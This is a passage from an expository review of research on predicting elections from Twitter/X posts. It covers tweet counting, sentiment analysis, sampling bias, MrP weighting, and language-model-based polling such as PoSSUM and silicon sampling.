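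(Gayo-Avello's review contains two small slips about these races. It gives the sentiment error in Massachusetts as 1.2 points and the counting error in Nevada as 2.1. The published shares give 1.1 and 1.9, which also reproduce the published averages.)

In Massachusetts, a researcher could easily have reported a success by including tweets sent after the polls closed. The group collected tweets until the day after the vote, and over the whole collection Martha Coakley had 46.75% of the mentions, less than a point from her 47.6% of the vote. Before election day, she had 53.9%. The full collection came closer to the result because Scott Brown received a third of all his mentions in the ten hours after the polls closed, when people were tweeting about his victory.

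The group also checked whether users' sentiment reflected their politics. About 14,000 of the Massachusetts users followed members of Congress on Twitter, and the group used the average voting record of those politicians as a rough measure of each user's leaning. This measure correlated with users' sentiment towards the two candidates in the expected direction, but the correlation was only −0.18, which explains about 3% of the variation.

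### American states and House districts

Gayo-Avello had already applied both methods to the 2008 presidential election, using tweets he could place in particular counties. He assigned each user a vote and added up the votes by state. The sentiment method was off by 13.10 points on average and the counting method by 15.87, while predicting the same result as in the previous election would have been off by 5.86. Weighting users by age reduced the sentiment method's error only to 11.61. According to the preprint of his review, the methods predicted that Obama would win every state, including Texas, which McCain won. Obama did win nationally, so a researcher who reported only the national winner could have called this a correct prediction.

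A model trained on one election might still help forecast the next. To test this, Huberty (2013), in *Multi-cycle forecasting of Congressional elections with social media*, trained a model on the 2010 elections to the House of Representatives and used it to forecast the 2012 elections. He searched Twitter daily for each Republican and Democratic candidate and collected about 260,000 messages for 313 districts in 2010 and 1.3 million for 369 districts in 2012.

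His model used two-word phrases instead of a list of positive and negative words. He replaced each candidate's name with a label for their party, so that "congressman Smith" in one district and "congressman Jones" in another became the same phrase. He then used several learning algorithms to identify which phrases were associated with a Democratic win, and combined their results. The most informative phrases either showed which party held the seat, such as "congressman" next to a candidate's label, or concerned issues such as healthcare reform.

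Huberty released his code in advance and published forecasts daily before the 2012 vote. Afterwards he changed only one thing, a programming error that had spoiled the last few days. The baseline is to predict that the party holding the seat keeps it:

| Districts | Number | Model correct | Baseline correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, held by Democrats | 200 | 86% | 69% |
| 2010, held by Republicans | 113 | 99% | 98% |
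| 2012, held by Democrats | 159 | 85% | 90% |
| 2012, held by Republicans | 189 | 90% | 91% |
| 2012, new districts | 21 | 67% | none |

Across the districts with a baseline, the model was correct about 91% of the time in 2010, compared with 79% for the baseline. In 2012 it was correct about 88% of the time, compared with 91% for the baseline. Huberty ran the 2010 test on data that he had not used to train the model, but those data came from the same election, when Democrats lost almost a third of the seats they held. The model could learn which phrases went with trouble for a Democrat that autumn, and those associations were out of date two years later. Huberty concludes that the issues people tweeted about, and the way they wrote about them, had changed too much for the model to work as well in 2012.

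Huberty tested simpler models on the same data. One predicted a Republican's vote share from the party's previous share and the candidate's share of mentions on Twitter. Like DiGrazia and colleagues, he found that mentions still predicted the vote after allowing for incumbency. The effect was statistically significant but tiny. A rise from 50% to 60% of the mentions went with about half a point more of the vote. Leaving out the tweets raised the typical error from 9.20 points to 9.31. In races within ten points, the model picked 63% of the winners in 2010 and 53% in 2012. Sentiment scores did little better. Adding them to the previous vote reduced the typical error from 7.43 points to 7.33, and alone they explained 3% of the variation.

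Incumbents also get more attention, which may explain why counts sometimes look predictive. In Democratic-held districts in 2012, the median Democratic candidate received 585 messages and the median Republican 164. Incumbents win about nine times in ten, so a count that favours them will be right about that often even if it contains no information about the campaign.

Metaxas and colleagues describe a study in which Google search volume predicted 81% of the winners in one group of races in 2008 but only 34% in the same group in 2010. Livne and colleagues modelled the 2010 races using candidates' tweets and other information. According to Gayo-Avello, the other information alone gave 81.5% accuracy, and adding the tweets raised it to 83.8%.

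### Smaller electorates, better results

The most favourable results came from outside the United States. The next table compares their errors with those from predicting a repeat of the previous election's result. Errors are in percentage points, and the Dutch ones are for shares of seats. Most of the figures are from Gayo-Avello's review.

| Election | Previous result repeated | Tweet counts | Sentiment |
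|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, February 2011 | 6.26 | 5.58 | 5.85 |
| Dutch Senate, 2011 | 2.38 | 0.89 or 1.33 | 2.00 |
| Singapore, May 2011 | 3.36 | 5.23 | not tested |
| France, presidential run-off, 2012 | 4.70 | not tested | 3.26 |
| France, first round for parliament, 2012 | 4.68 | not tested | 2.38 |

For the Irish election, Bermingham and Smeaton built a live tracker with an online news company and collected 32,578 tweets about five parties in the last weeks of the campaign. They fitted a regression to the campaign's polls using each party's share of all mentions, its share of the positive tweets, its share of the negative tweets, and its own balance of positive and negative tweets. The regression's error against the election result was 5.85 points, slightly more than that of a simple count of mentions. The review's figure of 3.67 points is the error against the polls used for the fit.

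Nine polls during the campaign missed the result by 1.61 points on average, and the exit poll missed by 1.08. Bermingham and Smeaton used polls to fit their model, but its error was more than three times as large as the polls' error.

The count's small advantage over the previous result also depended on which tweets were included. Bermingham and Smeaton tried nine sets of tweets, such as the last 24 hours or the last 1,000 tweets. Only the complete campaign collection gave an error below 6.26 points, while the other eight gave errors of 7.2 to 9.7 points. The estimates were too high for the Greens, whose supporters the researchers thought were unusually active online, and too low for Fianna Fáil, traditionally the largest party.

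The Dutch study looks like the clearest success. On 2 March 2011, voters chose 566 provincial representatives, who then chose the 75 members of the Senate. In *Predicting the 2011 Dutch Senate Election Results with Twitter*, Tjong Kim Sang and Bos (2012) reported that counting party names did not guarantee a good prediction, and that cleaner data and sentiment analysis improved it considerably. But Gayo-Avello calculated from their seat numbers that the raw count missed by an average of two-thirds of a seat per party, while the version with sentiment missed by one and a half. Another version had an error of 1.33 percentage points, which is one seat in a chamber of 75. He considered the counts competitive with traditional polls.

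The version with sentiment also used opinion polls to correct for the political leaning of Twitter users. Its predictions got better when Tjong Kim Sang and Bos replaced the Twitter data with the same value for every party, which presumably left only the polls to distinguish the parties.

In France, Ceron and colleagues used trained classifiers instead of word lists, and their estimates were clearly more accurate than using the previous election's result as the forecast. Gayo-Avello calls these results promising, although the polls were still more accurate. Singapore is the only case where Twitter could have made up for a lack of polls, because the country bans them before elections. Tweet counts there were less accurate than the previous election's result.

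### Three countries in 2014

A better test is to add tweets to polls and see whether the error falls. Tsakalidis, Papadopoulos and colleagues did this in *Predicting elections for multiple countries using Twitter and polls* (2015) for the May 2014 European Parliament elections in Germany, the Netherlands and Greece. They published their forecast for one of the three countries before the exit polls came out and used the same method for the other two.

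For each party and each day, they calculated 11 measures from Twitter, such as the party's share of tweets, its share of users and the proportion of positive tweets about it. They measured sentiment with English word lists translated by Google Translate. The twelfth input was the party's share in the polls, interpolated linearly between polls. They trained three standard regression algorithms on the last seven days of data and averaged the predictions for election day.

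To find out what the tweets added, they ran the same method with the polls alone. The average errors in points were:

| Method | Germany | Netherlands | Greece | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets and polls | 0.76 | 1.94 | 1.45 | 1.39 |
| Tweets and polls, without sentiment | 1.08 | 1.80 | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| Polls alone, same algorithms | 0.80 | 1.91 | 1.55 | 1.42 |
| Average of the last week's polls | 0.69 | 2.26 | 1.77 | 1.57 |
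| MetaPolls, a website that combines polls | 0.95 | 1.44 | 1.79 | 1.39 |
| Tweet counts alone | 9.13 | 2.66 | 4.29 | 5.36 |

Adding tweets reduced the average error by 0.03 points, lowering it slightly in Germany and Greece and raising it slightly in the Netherlands. Most of the improvement over the last week's polls came from treating the polls as a time series, which doesn't require tweets. As with the Pirate Party, tweet counts overstated support for Alternative für Deutschland, which got 25.8% of the German mentions and 7.1% of the vote.

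Tsakalidis and colleagues acknowledged that these figures cannot settle whether the tweets helped, and then repeated the comparison with training periods of one to five weeks. Their averaged forecast was more accurate with tweets in 10 of 15 cases, a statistically significant difference. The significance test probably overstates the evidence, because the 15 cases are five overlapping training periods for each of three elections. If a forecast for Greece was accurate by chance with one training period, it would probably be accurate with the other four as well.

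### A forecast before the British election of 2015

Burnap and colleagues tried to meet the critics' demands. Their paper is dated 6 May 2015, the day before the British general election, and uses 13.9 million tweets collected between late November and 9 March. They scored sentiment with software that rates emotional words, dropped tweets containing more than one search term, and counted the rest as intended votes unless they were clearly negative. They used each party's share of the total score as its estimated share of the vote.

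They also checked their keywords by hand. Of the tweets containing "Labour", 78.9% were about the Labour Party, but only 19.4% of those containing "Greens" were about the British Green Party, mostly because the word also picked up tweets about Australia's Greens. They reduced the two parties' scores accordingly.

The forecast converted votes into seats by applying the change in each party's national share since 2010 to every constituency. In Halesowen and Rowley Regis, which the Conservatives won by 41.2% to 36.6% in 2010, it put Labour ahead by 35.9% to 34.4%.

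The forecast was a hung parliament with Labour as the largest party, but the Conservatives won a majority. The Halesowen figures imply that the Conservatives' national vote share had fallen by 6.8 points since 2010 and Labour's by 0.7, but both actually rose by about a point.

The final polls, which had the two parties level, also pointed to a hung parliament. They missed the Conservatives' share by about 4 points, while the Twitter estimate missed it by 7 or 8. Burnap and colleagues could see before the vote that their seat total for the Scottish National Party was too low, because they could not tell which tweets came from Scotland. Only about 1% of tweets included a precise location.

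On election day, *Computer scientists use Twitter to predict UK general election result* (2015) announced another forecast, from a team at the University of Warwick and its partners. It combined tweets with polls, and the team believed it could be more accurate than traditional polls. Because such a method starts from the polls' figures, the tweets would have had to correct the polls' 7-point error in the Conservatives' lead.

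### Predictions after the event

None of the studies in Gayo-Avello's review published a prediction before the vote. A researcher who already knows the result can choose the dates, keywords and parties that fit it, even without intending to cheat. Metaxas and colleagues therefore proposed that researchers fix all these choices in advance. They also asked for a testable explanation of why a method should work. A pattern in candidates' tweets that predicted one election may disappear in the next, because campaigns change how they tweet.

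Kalampokis, Karamanou and colleagues, in *On Predicting Election Results using Twitter and Linked Open Data*, worked out in detail how tweets might have predicted the three main parties' shares of the vote in the 2010 British election. Franch, whose study Burnap and colleagues summarise, fitted YouGov's daily polls for the same election to the sentiment about the party leaders on several social networks. His final estimates were within one point of each party's vote, closer than YouGov's last poll. A model can be more accurate than the polls it learned from, but this one could not have learned from YouGov's polls that they overstated the Liberal Democrats. Part of its accuracy may be due to luck or to choices made after the election.

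Unpublished failures also make the method's record look better. Suppose 40 groups each use a method no better than chance to pick the winner of a close two-candidate race. About 20 will be right. If those 20 publish and only 5 of the others do, the method will appear to work 80% of the time. Gayo-Avello adds that published successes make failures harder to publish, because reviewers expect more proof from anyone who contradicts an accepted result. Despite this bias, only about half of the 16 attempts in his review succeeded.

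He softened his judgement a little between the two versions of the review. In the 2012 preprint he called Twitter's predictive power "rather exaggerated" and advised researchers to stop counting tweets. In the published version, which added the French results, he called it "somewhat exaggerated" and recommended trying tweet counts on as many elections as possible to settle the matter.

Publishing after the election matters less when estimating current polls than when forecasting the result, because a researcher can process the campaign's data in date order, as Lampos and colleagues did in 2013. This keeps later polls out of the fitting, but the keywords may still have been chosen in hindsight.

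Lampos and colleagues also replied to the critics, correctly, that polls miss election results too. This is a fair objection to judging a nowcast of polls by the vote, but it does not make tweets a better source. In Ireland the polls were more than three times as accurate as the tweets, and in Britain in 2015, one of the polls' worst years, they were still closer to the result.

Skoric, Liu and Jaidka's later review shows some progress since Gayo-Avello's, with trained classifiers doing better than word lists but worse than surveys. Large language models have since made it much easier to tell which side a tweet is on. They would have corrected many of the misreadings in the Senate races, but Burnap and colleagues would still not have known which tweets came from Scotland. Cerina's work on the 2024 American election starts with users rather than tweets, using a language model to estimate who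 each X user is and how they will vote.

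## Who tweets, and attempts to correct for it

Even a program that classified the sentiment of every tweet correctly would give wrong estimates if the people who tweet vote differently from everyone else. This difference can arise because only some people have an account, only some of those post about politics, and some of those who post do so far more often than others.

### From adults to tweets

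Pew Research Center, an American polling institute, surveyed 5,511 US adults in the first half of 2026. It found that 18% use X, down from 21% a year earlier. Use varies a lot with age, less with education and hardly at all with party:

| Characteristic | Share who use X (%) |
|---|---|
| Age | 18–29: 31; 30–49: 20; 50–64: 17; 65 or over: 7 |
| Sex | men: 23; women: 14 |
| Education | high school or less: 14; some college: 20; college degree: 22 |
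| Party, including people who lean towards it | Republican: 20; Democratic: 19 |

Even if X has as many Democratic users as Republican ones, one party's users may tweet more. Pew Research Center's *Republicans and Democrats on X differ over the site's politics* reports that in early 2025, after Elon Musk had bought the site and relaxed some of its rules, Republicans viewed it far more positively than Democrats did. If Democrats keep their accounts but post less, the tweets will lean Republican while each party's share of users in the table stays the same. Twitter once leaned Democratic, as the large majority for Obama among #twitvote users in 2008 showed.

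Most people with a Twitter account don't tweet on any given day. Cerina and Duch (2024), in *The 2024 US Presidential Election PoSSUM Poll*, cite a complete count of one day's tweets, which totaled 375 million from 40 million accounts. About 8 million of those accounts were American, while more than 50 million American adults used the site. Apart from hashtags about protests in Iran, only about 5% of the hashtags had a political theme. People who write about politics online are more interested in it and more likely to vote than other people.

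The accounts in that count posted nine times each on average, but an average doesn't show how much the heaviest users posted. Suppose six people support party A and four support party B. Everyone tweets once except one supporter of B, who tweets 20 times. Party B then has 40% of the people but 79% of the tweets.

Fake and automated accounts make these problems worse, because one operator can pose as many people. If 30 accounts in a sample of 1,000 are fakes that support the same party, they raise that party's share from 40% to 41.8%, or from 2% to 4.9%. *The democratic ethics of artificially intelligent polling* (Cerina and Roumeas, 2025) discusses the objection that malicious actors could use this weakness to distort published estimates and so change how people vote. Such actors would have the most reason to activate the accounts shortly before an election.

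### A bias that stays the same and one that changes

Calibration corrects a constant bias but not a changing one, as a small example shows. Suppose that a program identifies every author's party without error, and that supporters of party A tweet half as often as other people. If A's true support is $p$, its supporters write this share of the tweets:

$$\frac{0.5p}{0.5p + (1-p)}$$

When A has 40% of the voters, its supporters write 25% of the tweets. When A has 44%, they write 28.2%. A researcher who fits a line with an intercept to these two points gets both polls exactly right, although Twitter underrates the party by about 15 points each time. Then a scandal about party B makes A's supporters tweet as often as everyone else:

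| Month | A's true support | How often A's supporters tweet, compared with others | Their share of tweets | Calibrated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 40% | half as often | 25.0% | 40% |
| March | 44% | half as often | 28.2% | 44% |
| April | 40% | equally often | 40.0% | 59% |

In April the share of tweets is correct for the first time, but the estimate is wrong by 19 points. The researcher cannot tell from the tweets whether people have changed their minds or only started tweeting.

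Something similar happened to the volume of tweets in 2008. Gayo-Avello found that tweets about Obama and his running mate outnumbered those about John McCain until he chose Sarah Palin as his running mate at the end of August. The McCain ticket then drew more tweets until the last debate in October, when the Obama ticket regained the lead.

### One vote per person

Counting people instead of tweets removes the effect of heavy users. In the April example, it would give the correct 40% if everyone tweeted at least once each month. It would not help if the scandal had prompted people who never tweeted before to start.

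The Greek referendum of 2015 shows how large the remaining error can be. In *Nowcasting the Stance of Social Media Users in a Sudden Vote*, Tsakalidis, Cristea and colleagues (2018) tried to predict how individual Twitter users would vote on the bailout terms offered by Greece's creditors. To find users with a clear position for testing the model, two Greek speakers read the tweets of 2,700 people who had used more than three referendum hashtags. The two readers agreed on a Yes or No for 2,197 of them.

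Of these users, 77% supported No, compared with 61.3% in the referendum. Each person counted once, and the readers almost never disagreed about which side someone was on, so misread tweets can explain very little of the 16-point gap. The rest comes from who was on Twitter and who used the hashtags. Tsakalidis and colleagues attribute it to the demographic bias of Twitter's users.

The 2013 model of British and Austrian voting intention went beyond counting each person once by learning a separate weight for each user from past polls. Those weights can correct a steady bias, but they go out of date if users change how they behave.

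### Weighting by age and place

Gayo-Avello found the ages of about 2,500 of the Twitter users in his 2008 collection by looking up their names and locations in online public records. He then tried to correct the sample by weighting it, as pollsters do.

People aged 30 to 44 were 54.5% of these users but 29% of voters, so each should count as 29/54.5, or 0.53, of a person. People aged 18 to 29 were 23.7% of the users and 18% of voters, so each counts as 0.76 of a person. People 45 and older were 21.8% of the users and 53% of voters, so each counts as 2.4 people.

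The correction reduced the average error across his seven states only slightly, and it made almost no difference whether he used the turnout of 2004 or 2008. In Indiana the error fell from 14.2 points to 8.6, but in Texas it fell only from 20.3 to 19.3, and in North Carolina it rose from 16.4 to 18.0.

Age weighting assumes that a 50-year-old who tweets about the election votes like other 50-year-olds. That was probably false in 2008, because Obama's supporters tweeted far more than McCain's. An estimate based only on the #twitvote users, whose votes did not have to be inferred, had an average error of 35 points, nearly three times the error of the word list. The word list did better because it misclassified many Obama voters as McCain voters, which offset part of the bias toward Obama.

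Geography was another source of error. In all seven states, more densely populated counties voted more Democratic, and in five of them the share of people on Twitter was also higher in denser counties. Weighting by location would require knowing where users live, but only about half of the profiles had a usable location.

A larger collection would not have solved the problem, because the margins of error in the seven states would already have been between 1.5 and 3.9 points if the users had been a random sample. Gayo-Avello compares this with the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine that polled its own readers, telephone subscribers and car owners in 1936. It predicted a landslide for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won with 61% of the vote. Gayo-Avello advised identifying users' age, income, sex and race and weighting by all of them.

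### MrP

Weighting by many characteristics at once soon leaves too few people in each group. Six age groups, two sexes, five ethnic groups, five income brackets and 51 states make more than 15,000 combinations, and a sample of 1,000 leaves nearly all of them empty. Multilevel regression and poststratification, or MrP, uses a model to fill in the empty ones. *Visualising Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (Amaliah, 2022) describes the method's two stages.

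First, a regression estimates support in each combination, or cell, from the characteristics that define it. If the sample has few people in a cell, the estimate relies mostly on what the model has learned about age, education and so on from everyone else. Second, the researcher averages the cells, counting each by its size in the population. If $\theta_j$ is the estimated support in cell $j$ and $N_j$ the number of voters in it, the result is

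$$\theta = \frac{\sum_j N_j\theta_j}{\sum_j N_j}.$$

The next table is an invented example with four cells, for an electorate of 1,000 voters and a sample of 100 X users:

| Cell | Voters | X users in sample | Supporters of Labour among them | Raw share | Share after modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, degree | 150 | 50 | 30 | 60% | 60% |
| Under 50, no degree | 300 | 30 | 12 | 40% | 40% |
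| 50 or over, degree | 150 | 18 | 9 | 50% | 50% |
| 50 or over, no degree | 400 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 32% |

Labour has 53% in the whole sample. Weighting the raw shares by the number of voters makes the estimate worse, raising it to 68.5%, because the two people in the last row represent 400 voters and both happen to support Labour.

The model can use the other rows. Among people under 50, those without a degree are 20 points less likely to support Labour. Among graduates, those aged 50 or over are 10 points less likely. Starting from 60% and subtracting both gives 30% for the last row, and the two actual respondents pull the estimate up slightly, to 32%. The weighted average is then 41.3%. (A real model would work on a scale that keeps shares between 0 and 100%, and would also adjust the first three rows a little.)

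MrP can work well even with very unrepresentative samples. Cerina and Duch (2023), in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, cite an earlier study that used it on a huge sample of Xbox players to forecast the 2012 presidential election state by state, with good results.

Its main assumption is that people in the sample vote like everyone else in their cell. If Labour has 32% among older X users without degrees but only 25% among the rest of that cell, the estimate in the example will be nearly three points too high, and no amount of X data could reveal the error. Cerina and Duch acknowledge in their 2024 article that X users may differ from otherwise identical people who are not on X.

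### Turning posts into survey answers

MrP requires each user's age, sex, education and vote, which few users state. In a 2023 paper, Roberto Cerina and Raymond Duch proposed using a language model to infer these from users' posts. This produces a table laid out like survey data, with one row for each user and one column for each question, although the users did not answer the questions.

Cerina and Duch tested their method on the 2020 American election. They collected tweets that mentioned Trump or Biden, gave GPT-3.5 each user's name, self-description and last ten tweets, and asked it for the user's sex, age group, ethnicity, income, education, 2016 vote and 2020 vote. In a revised version of the paper (2025), they compared its answers with those of paid human workers who had seen the same tweets.

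In the published counts for the 2020 vote, the model and the workers gave the same label to 81% of 3,537 users. They disagreed about which of the two main candidates a user supported in only 90 cases, but they disagreed much more often about whether a user would vote at all. The workers labeled 354 users as nonvoters and the model labeled 366, but only 71 users were in both groups.

The demographic labels were less reliable. Cerina and Duch calculated that if GPT-3.5 replaced one of two human annotators who mostly agreed, a net 590 people in a sample of 1,000 would move into the top income bracket, above $100,000, and a net 183 would be relabeled as college graduates. MrP uses these labels to assign each user to a cell, so an error puts even a correctly identified vote in the wrong group.

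Cerina and Duch also correct for the platform's political lean. Suppose 70% of the sampled users support the Democrats, but the party has 50% in national polls. Democrats are then $(0.7/0.5)/(0.3/0.5) = 2.33$ times as likely to be in the sample as other people. They divide the odds of voting Democratic in every cell by 2.33, so a cell with 70% support in the sample falls to 50%, and a cell with 50% falls to 30%.

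The correction works only if the researcher already knows the true national share. For this, Cerina and Duch used the poll-based forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight. So, as in the UK 2010 study, the overall level of support came from polls, and the tweets mainly contributed differences between places and groups.

The estimates of the Republican lead over the Democrats in each state had a root mean square error of 6 points with ten tweets per user, compared with 5 for FiveThirtyEight. A much simpler method, adding the national change since 2016 to each state's 2016 result, had an error of 3 points, although it used the actual national change, which was known only after the election.

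Having more tweets from each user mattered more than having more users. A sample of 30,154 people with five tweets each gave an error of 10 points, while the sample with ten tweets each had only 4,459 people. Using the human workers' labels gave an error of 11 points.

The X data contained some information that was not in the old results. States moved by different amounts between 2016 and 2020, and the ten-tweet estimates explained 22% of those differences for the Democrats and more than 40% for the Republicans. FiveThirtyEight explained about 60% for both.

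Over the last 30 days, the daily estimates of the Democratic vote had a correlation of 0.83 with FiveThirtyEight's polling average, but for the Republicans the correlation was only 0.2. With five tweets per user, or with human labels, the Republicans appeared to lose ground throughout October. Cerina and Duch considered whether Democrats were really speaking up more as the vote approached, but concluded that poor labelling was a more likely explanation.

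GPT-3.5's training data ran until September 2021, ten months after the election, so it may have included the result. Cerina and Duch thought this was unlikely to have affected the labels of individual users. A better test was to use the method before an election.

### PoSSUM

Cerina did that in 2024 with PoSSUM, short for Protocol for Surveying Social-media Users with Multimodal LLMs. He ran five polls between August and late October, each with about 1,000 X users, and published them during the campaign. PoSSUM used GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, before Kamala Harris became the Democratic candidate.

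After collecting users through the political and trending-topic searches, the program discarded those without a location and those it had already polled in the past 30 days. GPT-4o then excluded accounts that did not belong to real people and users who lived outside the United States. It judged whether an account was real by how the profile looked, so a well-made fake could pass.

The program then set a quota for each combination of sex, age, ethnicity, income and 2020 vote, equal to the number of such people expected in a random sample of the population. GPT-4o predicted which group each user belonged to, and the program dropped users whose group was already full. Some quotas always went unfilled, especially those for the youngest and oldest adults.

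Cerina gave GPT-4o each remaining user's profile, picture and last 20 posts, or last 40 if the user came from a trending topic. For each survey question, the model chose an answer, explained the choice and rated from 0 to 100 how speculative the answer was. Cerina asked the vote question in four ways, for example with and without the state's 2020 results, and took the most common answer. The published estimates include users for whom the model rated its answer as almost pure speculation.

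Finally, he used MrP to turn the answers into estimates for every state. The last poll, from 17 to 26 October, had just over 1,050 users and gave these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| State contests called correctly | 50 of 51 (it missed Nevada) |
| Chance of a Trump victory | 65% |
| Error in the Republican lead, all states (RMSE) | 7.3 points |
| Error in the Republican lead, seven swing states (RMSE) | about 3 points |
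| Average bias in the state leads | 2.6 points against Trump |
| Results inside the 90% intervals | 61% |

The large overall error came mostly from safe states, where the model pulled the estimates too far towards the national average without changing the predicted winners. About nine in ten of the intervals should have contained the result, but far fewer did because they were much too narrow. PoSSUM also ranked the seven swing states in the wrong order.

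PoSSUM's accuracy was in the middle of the range for conventional pollsters in the states they both covered. Its typical error was 1.1 points lower than YouGov's and 0.5 points lower than that of the *New York Times* and Siena, but 1.4 points higher than Emerson's and 2.2 points higher than AtlasIntel's. That is respectable for a sample averaging about 20 people per state, but with so few people, most of the information about a state must come from the model and not from the state's X users.

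PoSSUM overestimated most of the minor candidates. Across all five polls, it put Robert F. Kennedy Jr. 3.6 points too high on average and Cornel West 3 points too high. Cerina suggests several reasons. The search terms named these candidates, which brought in their supporters. GPT-4o's training data came from a time when Kennedy was doing well in the polls, and it had not been given the information that he had since endorsed Trump.

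These mistakes also affected the contest between Trump and Harris. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.8 points, and PoSSUM estimated his lead there at between 1 and 6.6 points. Cerina thinks PoSSUM probably overestimated the lead because the votes it wrongly gave to West came mostly from Harris. Its correct call in Wisconsin may therefore be partly due to one error offsetting another.

### What the 2020 vote contributed

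Cerina used the 2020 results in four parts of PoSSUM. He used them to set the quotas and included them in one version of the question to GPT-4o about the vote. His regression predicted the 2024 vote partly from the user's inferred 2020 vote and the state's 2020 result. He also adjusted the population table, which he built from census data and a survey of 60,000 people, to match how each state voted in 2020.

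This is a sensible way to deal with the political lean of X, which weighting by age cannot remove. If too many people in the sample voted for Trump in 2020, their answers count for less. But the weighting cannot correct for people on X changing their minds at a different rate from everyone else. Suppose half of the electorate voted for Biden, and 10% of them have since switched to Trump, but only 4% of the Biden voters who post on X have. The estimate will then be 3 points too high for Harris.

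The past vote also makes it easy to predict the winner of most states, because few states switch parties. In 2024 only six did, all from Biden to Trump, so predicting the same party as in 2020 would have been right in 45 of 51 contests. Biden had won Georgia by 0.2 points, Arizona by 0.3, Wisconsin by 0.6, Pennsylvania by 1.2, Nevada by 2.4 and Michigan by 2.8.

PoSSUM's last poll estimated that the Republican lead had improved by 2.5 points nationally since 2020. Adding 2.5 points to the 2020 result in every state moves five of the six states that flipped to Trump and leaves only Michigan wrong, which is also 50 out of 51, using no state-level data from 2024. Any uniform change between about 3 and 7 points would have called all 51 correctly. The actual national change was 5.9 points.

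The estimates for groups of voters are a harder test. The next table shows the change in the Republican lead since 2020, in points. The comparison is the actual result for the country as a whole and the average of other pollsters for each group:

| Voters | PoSSUM | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| White | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Black | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| Hispanic | 1.1 | 18.9 |
| Aged 25–34 | 8.2 | 11.8 |
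| Aged 65 or over | 0.0 | −3.0 |
| College degree | 3.5 | 13.5 |

Cerina points out that PoSSUM had the direction right for every group except the oldest. But almost every group moved towards the Republicans, so predicting a small Republican gain in each would have done equally well. For 10 of the 13 groups he lists, PoSSUM's estimated change was between 0 and 3.5 points. Its estimate for Black voters is better evidence that the posts added information, since the change was large and nearly matched the other polls, while YouGov's polls showed a change of only 0.5 points.

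PoSSUM did worst on Hispanic voters, missing almost all of their move to the Republicans. This probably explains its error in Nevada, and its estimate for Arizona was also less accurate than those for the other swing states. Cerina suspects that GPT-4o relied on stereotypes and labelled right-leaning Hispanic users as white, which would have put their votes in the wrong demographic cells.

### Did it follow opinion from week to week?

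An accurate estimate at the end of a campaign does not show that the earlier estimates were accurate, or that the method would have detected a change in opinion. A researcher who assumed in August that every state would move 5 points towards the Republicans, and used no data from X after that, would have predicted the winner of every state correctly in November.

Cerina tested whether PoSSUM's five polls rose and fell with the polling average. Nationally, the estimated probability of a positive correlation was 0.18, whereas chance alone would give 0.5. It was above 0.5 for only three groups (women, Black voters and people aged 25 to 34), and clearly so only for Black voters. He calls the test inconclusive. YouGov did little better, at 0.38 nationally, and the polling average he compared both with was itself noisy.

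Five polls of this size were unlikely to give a clear answer. The first had Trump on 47% and Harris on 46%, and the second had Trump on 47% and Harris on 48%, in line with other polls at the time. Differences that small are well within the sampling error. Two random samples would need about 4,800 people each for a 2-point change to be statistically significant, and labelling errors and uneven weights raise that number.

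These sample sizes also make it hard to use PoSSUM as a nowcast like the one in the UK 2010 study, which had a new estimate for almost every daily poll. Pooling several weeks of users would reduce chance error but cause the same delay as smoothing daily scores.

### Real users and simulated ones

In 2026 much of the argument about artificial intelligence in polling concerned a different method, silicon sampling. Companies ask a language model to answer as a person of a given age, sex and background, then add up the answers. New Statesman (2026) reports that the news site Axios cited a figure on trust in doctors and nurses from Aaru, a New York start-up that simulates its respondents.

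*AI polls are fake polls*, an article in forecaster Nate Silver's newsletter Silver Bulletin, argues that polls are meant to collect new data and simulations collect none. PoSSUM partly escapes this criticism because it uses recent posts by real people. But when a user's posts don't mention politics, GPT-4o bases its answer on what it has learned about similar people, so the answer is simulated. The more such users there are, the closer PoSSUM comes to silicon sampling.

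Other researchers avoid social media data. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) mentions the biased selection of people on these platforms as a limitation, and instead asks a language model how people with given demographic profiles are likely to vote. This removes the need to find representative users, but also the only source of information about this week's opinions. The bias may also remain. As *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) explains, the hope that models reflect public opinion rests partly on the opinions shared online, which come from people who choose to post.

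A draft paper by Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) reports that language models also estimate the opinions of rarer groups poorly, and that their predictions can change dramatically when the same information appears in a different order. Cerina randomised the order of the questions for this reason.

Cerina also raises the possibility that the 2024 estimates came mostly from GPT-4o's general knowledge, and that simple demographic prompts would have produced similar results without any tweets. Nobody can settle this by rerunning the experiment, because OpenAI has changed the model since then and newer models may know who won. He proposes recruiting people who agree both to answer a survey and to share their posts, to measure how often a language model infers a person's vote correctly.
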